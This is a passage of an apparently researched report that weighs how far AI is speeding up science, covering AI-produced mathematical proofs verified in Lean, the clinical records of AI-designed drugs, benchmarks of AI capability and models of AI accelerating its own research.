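Hindustan Times describes the result as addressing a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows a smooth force in a proof of breakdown, so that would not disqualify the result. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, and another model took 17 hours to write the Lean version. At an assumed price of $10 to $30 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $1.3 million to $3.9 million, more than the $1 million prize.

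People chose the problem and organised the work. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It first set nearly 100 agents to work on the related Euler equations, then scaled up. Mathematicians had sensed for some time that they were close, and Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Without AI, people might therefore have finished only a few years after September 2026.

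In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. According to Buzzard's Xena post, 290 theorems come with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. That leaves about 252 manuscripts, or 35%, with code that at least states the main result. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures among these, but in mid-November nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of them.

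OpenAI has retracted three of the unformalised manuscripts, under 1% of them, because of a sign error. The true error rate could be much higher, since people find mistakes only when they look for them.

The Riemann hypothesis was also unusually easy to check, because Mathlib already contained every definition it needed. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

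Counting the problems AI has solved also requires knowing which ones were still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found published solutions that the website tracking the problems had missed. AI systems have since produced new solutions to several Erdős problems. But the problems vary greatly in difficulty, and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many a system tried.

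### When no program can check the result

Even a verified theorem can be weaker than its publicity suggests. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem, about the mathematics behind particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit accepts that there is a Lean proof but objects that it establishes only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, that form counts only if the proof also establishes further properties, and Woit says OpenAI's does not. If he is right, the proof is valid but the announcement was misleading. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what the theorem means.

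A proof would not be enough to establish a theory of physics. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI with a Stanford affiliation, posted a preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity. He had worked on it for months with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which processed about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). Chandrasekaran chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers, while the AI helped with calculations and proofs. He says it takes human judgement to tell whether such a result is legitimate.

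The preprint covers only gravity in a vacuum. One step rests on an argument described in a footnote as heuristic, meaning plausible but unproven, and the theory offers nothing that anyone can currently measure, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), the physicist Oppenheim writes that the theory sidesteps some of the field's old problems and assumes others away. Oppenheim supports a rival theory, so his criticism calls for some caution. But 科技日报's *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026) reports that Woit also saw no substantial progress, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri saw some.

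Strangers with no knowledge of the argument could confirm the Riemann proof in a day, but specialists have to read this physics paper and argue about its assumptions. Farmer (2026) points out in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that even if they all agreed, physicists would still have to test the theory by observation. Theories in most other sciences need the same kind of testing. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can supply original thinking at the highest level, which many people doubted a year ago, but they don't show how fast anyone can run an experiment.

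### More papers or more knowledge?

Outside mathematics, researchers have mostly had to measure AI's effect by counting publications. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) analysed about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a drop of almost 5% in the range of topics scientists studied and of 22% in their engagement with one another's work.

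We cannot conclude that AI tripled anyone's output, because scientists who adopt new tools early may work in richer laboratories or faster-growing fields, and would then publish more anyway. Most of the papers also predate modern chatbots, so the study mainly concerns older kinds of machine learning. The narrowing is easier to explain, because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists toward questions that are already well studied. This can help individual careers even if scientists collectively explore less.

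A randomised comparison inside a real laboratory would be much better evidence, but the one economists thought they had was discredited after six months. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they used an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn, so its figures are not evidence either way. Prominent economists had praised the paper, but outsiders had no way to check its data as Lean can check a proof.

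Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that more papers may do harm. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century without a matching rise in progress, so they doubt that a shortage of papers is holding science back. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the jam. Careless use of AI also adds errors that others must find. And accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory, as when astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept improving their forecasts by adding more circles to the planets' paths.

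Formal verification answers their point about errors, but only in mathematics, and even there human attention is scarce. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts support a large formalisation effort but fear that a rushed one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker, though, if AI helps scientists absorb results as well as produce them. Alpöge and Claude took an argument from OpenAI's release and within six weeks had used it on the way to the Riemann hypothesis. One case can't establish a trend, and Alpöge was exceptionally well prepared to see the argument's uses.

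## Evidence from laboratories and clinical trials

Drug development is a good test of Amodei's forecast because AI already does some of the intellectual work, while most of the physical work remains. Only trials in people can show that a medicine is safe and works. AI has cut years from the design of at least one drug, and another drug designed with AI has done well in large trials. But Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet approved any AI-designed drug.

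### From target to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, often a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes how the target behaves, then test the best candidate in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly test safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug helps patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug, in hundreds or thousands of people. Regulators then review the results.

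Developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years, according to NDTV. Cancer drugs take longer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases of clinical trials alone, and a less than 5% chance of passing all three.

AI has shortened the discovery stage most. The best-documented case is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives the usual time as four to five years.

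That is a saving of about three years. It would shorten an 11-year path, the middle of NDTV's range, to eight years, making the whole project about 1.4 times faster. Even if discovery took no time, the remaining 6.5 years would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times. To go ten times faster, a company would have to finish everything, including trials, in 13 months. The saving may also be less than three years, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual discovery time as three to five years, and at the low end of that range AI saved only 18 months.

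Rentosertib's actual timeline is less impressive than the calculation. The drug entered Phase I in 2021, and the first patient in Phase III took it on 9 September 2026. In Insilico Medicine's announcement (2026), the trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030. Approval would then come eight or nine years after the first human test. Adding the 18 months of discovery brings the total to at least nine and a half years, only slightly shorter than usual. A larger company might have moved faster between trials, but better AI would not have helped much with that.

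| Stage | Usual record | Rentosertib | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 to 5 years | 18 months | Much faster |
| Phase I | 40–65% of drugs pass | Passed; 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial | Perhaps a higher pass rate |
| Phase II | About 40% pass | Promising result in 71 patients | No clear change |
| Phase III and review | Under 5% of cancer drugs pass all three phases | Began in 2026; approval in 2029 or 2030 at best | Too early to tell |

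### What AlphaFold has and has not changed

AlphaFold earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, and its accuracy is not in serious doubt. Its effect on medicine is harder to establish. A chemist can use a protein's shape to design a molecule that fits it, but can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

Even the design problem remains partly open. In the podcast *Will AI solve medicine?*, Dattani and Trefethen discuss a blog post by the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls that papers in the 2000s gave the impression that researchers had solved protein docking by 2003 and enzyme design by 2008. Both are still active areas of research. Wilke attributes this impression to researchers choosing problems where they had plenty of data and a good chance of success, such as those involving proteins that dissolve in water, which are easier to work with than proteins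 attached to cell membranes.

The most direct test of AlphaFold's value for drug discovery is Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to build on it. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, the company says its newer system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases, where the protein and drug least resemble the training data. If so, AlphaFold 3 gets fewer than half of those cases right. No outside group has replicated the company's result.

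Isomorphic has not yet reported giving a drug to a human. Hassabis had said its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. On 17 November, six weeks before the new deadline, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and described its first programmes as still heading towards trials. Including two earlier rounds, investors have put in $7.7 billion.

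Isomorphic has 17 candidate molecules, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. If all 17 entered trials and did as well as the average cancer drug, fewer than one would be expected to pass. Isomorphic's investors are counting on a much higher success rate, and it will take several years to find out whether they are right.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

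Jayatunga and colleagues made the first industry-wide count of trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They looked at more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. They defined AI-discovered drugs broadly, including old drugs for which AI had found a new use. In Phase I, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the historical rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 did, which is about normal, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

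These samples are so small that, by standard statistics, the true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase I and from 12% to 74% in Phase II. The pattern still makes sense. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients at all. AI may be good at designing molecules with good drug properties without being any better than people at choosing targets. Another explanation is that AI companies have mostly worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

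If the Phase I advantage is real, about 35 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would pass the first two phases, compared with 16 to 26 in the past. Companies would waste less money, but each successful drug would take just as long.

Later evidence has not changed this picture much. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* found that AI-discovered drugs move through trials at rates similar to those of other drugs. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several disappointments, including a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, whose target Verge Genomics' AI identified, also failed in an early trial. Most drugs fail, so a few failures show only that AI has not removed the risk.

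Zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, has the best Phase III results. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Insilico claims the first Phase III trial for a drug from *generative* AI, a narrower category. In two trials with a total of 1,801 patients, 61% and 52% of those on zasocitinib had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for review and should decide by the end of March 2027.

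This is strong evidence that AI can help design a good drug. But scientists already understood the target, and Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a drug, Sotyktu, that acts on it. Zasocitinib clearly beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison, but other new pills have results close to zasocitinib's. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that up to 55% of patients on Johnson & Johnson's Icotyde reached the same 90% improvement, though comparisons between separate trials are unreliable.

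Rentosertib is a harder test, because AI chose the target as well. Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo, with 17 or 18 in each group. They mainly tested safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath, which falls as the disease gets worse.

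After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at −10 to 250 ml. The drug may well work, but chance could still explain the result. The data on patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

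The Phase III trial of rentosertib should settle the question. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial is planned to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks and measure how much lung capacity they lose in that time. If rentosertib succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that AI can find a new way to treat a disease, as well as a better molecule for an existing approach.

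### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, according to The Economist. Reuters described the find as a novel enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

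Both accounts could be partly true, since Claude may have noticed something the group had missed. But if the group is right, any measure of how long the discovery took has to include the group's four years of work, because AI supplied only the last step. It is also too early to count the system as a major discovery in Amodei's sense. CRISPR became one because thousands of laboratories came to rely on it, and a potential successor would have to be used as widely.

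### The argument over curing disease within a decade

Amodei and Hassabis both think that AI could end major diseases within about a decade. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed a similar claim from another technology leader, that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, as "complete BS", according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. Leiden says Vertex had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds and that none produced a working drug.

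Others object that scientists know too little biology. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies medical AI, argues that current models lack the deep causal understanding needed to produce cures reliably. He nonetheless considers himself a Hassabis "superfan", according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, says people are "sort of like a toddler in the language of biology" (Angelo, 2026). In his reply to Amodei, Ricks also called randomised trials in humans the "long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest.

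The objection about biology is weaker than the one about trials. Rentosertib entered trials in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so today's trial results mostly reflect much older AI. Vertex's experience is also weak evidence about what a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could do. Such a system might choose drug targets far better than people do, but its drugs would still have to go through trials, and researchers would still have to wait just as long to see how patients' diseases progressed.

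Drug companies have interests of their own, including a reason to defend their expertise, but they are also paying for AI. AstraZeneca is paying the AI company Insitro $40 million upfront in a deal that could be worth about $1.5 billion, so almost all the money depends on later success. Drugmakers often write contracts this way, so the terms show how little they pay for early promise in general, not how they judge AI in particular.

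### Could trials be much shorter?

Better drugs would make some trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Zasocitinib's advantage over placebo was so large that about a dozen patients per group could have demonstrated it, but Takeda submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients.

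One reason to test so many people is safety. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. AI might one day predict such harms, but Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey says current models struggle with "off-target" effects, which are unintended effects elsewhere in the body. He estimates, according to Rawat, that these cause about a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages. If AI prevented a quarter of Phase II failures, the success rate would rise from about 40% to 55%, which would be valuable, though nearly half of drugs would still fail at that stage.

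Regulators could also accept surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. If 12 weeks of lung measurements were enough for rentosertib, its Phase III treatment period would be nine months shorter. However, a surrogate can improve without any benefit to the patient. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although experts disagreed about whether it slowed the disease. Its maker, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024.

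Treatments for ageing would depend even more on surrogates, because a trial that measured lifespan would take decades. Insilico says rentosertib reduced patients' biological age on six "clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body. Nobody yet knows whether a drug that lowers those readings also lengthens life.

Reforms that let companies overlap the phases of trials could save years, but faster paperwork would save less time. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 under its priority process, so its decision should take seven months at most. For the Covid-19 vaccines, companies prepared each trial phase before the last had finished, and governments paid for manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. US regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

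The development of Covid-19 vaccines supports both sides of the argument. It shows that a rich society willing to spend enough can cut a process that normally takes many years to 11 months. But the speed did not come from faster thinking. Moderna drew on years of earlier research and designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so even instant design would have saved only those days.

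Unlike most trials, the vaccine trials also had tens of thousands of volunteers and a fast-spreading disease, so enough volunteers caught Covid-19 within four months to show that the vaccines worked. Alzheimer's develops over years, so researchers testing a drug to prevent it have to wait much longer for people in the placebo group to become ill.

A cancer drug that spent the average 10.8 years in trials would have had to start them by about January 2026 to meet Amodei's deadline of November 2036. If reforms and better drugs halved the length of trials, the drug could start as late as mid-2031. AI would then have about four and a half years to find treatments for the many different diseases called cancer, and doctors would still need time to get those treatments to patients.

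## How fast AI capability is rising, and whether AI speeds up its own development

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists, so his forecast also depends on when that happens. People who expect powerful AI soon mostly extrapolate two measures of AI ability, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Many of them also expect both measures to rise faster, because AI companies now use AI to build better AI.

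### Time horizons and the Epoch index

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

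*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains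 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs, which makes the scale more trustworthy for today's longer tasks.

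The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a gain of 17 points in 13 months would mean a doubling about every four months, in line with METR's recent trend. The agreement is partly circular, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

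### Why success on a benchmark is not performance in a job

METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. The people METR times on its tasks resemble new hires, and someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner. The tasks mostly involve software, and a program can score the results. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that can't be scored that way. The AI agents METR tested did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

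The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with data on real research tasks inside AI companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap, since an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but Naam's gap is much larger.

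The 80% threshold makes the gap look especially wide. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, several times shorter than METR's figure for Mythos Preview but not 33 times shorter. Real tasks also fail because the request was vague or a tool broke, and those failures hurt an 80% score most. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but the right adjustment is uncertain.

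Automating a job still requires high reliability, so Naam's figures are more relevant to automation. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers.

### When a feedback loop speeds up or fades

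If AI can do AI research, better AI means more research, which means still better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study when this loop would keep accelerating without any more chips or human researchers. They start from an idea production function like the one economists apply to research in general. Here the ideas are improvements in software efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

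Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. Suppose too that improvements get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the one before. How quickly efficiency then grows depends on the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The table assumes the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

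| | Return of 2 | Return of 1 | Return of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per doubling, relative to the one before | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 2.6 years | 4 years | 15 years |

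With a return of 2, the work grows 1.4 times at each step while the AI workforce doubles, so each step takes about 70% as long as the last. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after 41 months, but real software would reach a limit first. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

Scarce computing power can stop the acceleration much earlier, because AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, doubling the AI workforce without adding chips for experiments would raise total research effort by only 41%. Even with a return of 2, that increase would only just offset the extra work needed for the next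 doubling, so every doubling would take 12 months. If experiments contributed more than thinking, each doubling would take longer than the last.

The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall if thinking can't easily replace experiments, because each further increase in thinking would help less. An attempt to measure how far one can replace the other in AI research was inconclusive.

### What the companies report about themselves

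Most of the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

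In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Anthropic also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In its public risk report in August, it had similarly said that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a speedup well below twofold.

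OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a further goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's later figures suggest that the intern system needs a lot of human help. In October, agents working alone succeeded at only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) but poorly at writing the code that runs finished models (25%).

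OpenAI also counts 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This measures how much researchers use agents, and it includes agent work that fails.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens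 if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

This finding is newer than Anthropic's September statement and includes unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone, apart from a jump with Mythos. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, a common name for the feedback loop.)

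Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

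The faster pace also has other possible explanations. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

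Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure and a twofold overall speed-up could both be right, because by Amdahl's law, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even an earlier claim of a fourfold gain as very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything.

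### Can agents do research that experts accept?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. Still, the agents failed at the part of research beyond engineering, which coding benchmarks don't test.

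The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026. In 2025, one of three papers it had written passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. That is an achievement, but workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences, and passing review doesn't show that other researchers will find a paper useful.

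METR has also tested whether AI agents can improve work that people have already refined. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version to start from and up to $10,000 of computing each, and they made only small contributions. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Mythos Preview made some training code run 52 times faster in a company test.

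*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers one explanation for such differences. It compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. A large gain on code that still has many easy improvements left is therefore weak evidence of how fast agents can advance the frontier.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

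Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain the acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

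METR's doubling of pace is consistent with this. A loop that falls short of the condition still makes progress faster than it would be without AI, but progress can't keep accelerating unless companies add chips or people. The 9% figure is also very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If engineers overstate how much AI helps them, though, the true figure is even further below 15%.

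Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says METR's findings made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks a doubling without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. But a shortage could still appear later, and some improvements may work only in larger models, which need more chips to train.

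Companies can also slow this feedback loop themselves, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after safety incidents.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce the AI that Amodei describes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI software, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones. An automated test can quickly measure whether new training code runs faster, so AI can practise on millions of examples. Nobody can tell whether a drug target was a good choice until patients have taken the drug, so AI may improve much more slowly at choosing targets.

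## Estimating the gain to GDP from the tasks AI can do

AI can raise GDP by making existing work cheaper, even if it doesn't speed up research. To estimate this gain, economists divide the economy into tasks, such as writing code, answering customers or laying bricks, and estimate how much AI could save on each. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and say that most studies of AI and growth use it. The forecasts they review range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. An extra 3.5 points a year would add about 40% to output per hour within ten years, while an extra 0.12 points would barely show up in the statistics.

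### Hulten's theorem

The basic formula has only two terms:

gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. This calculation uses a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Nobody has to trace which firms buy bookkeeping from which others, because in an efficient economy the task's share of GDP already reflects how much the rest of the economy relies on it.

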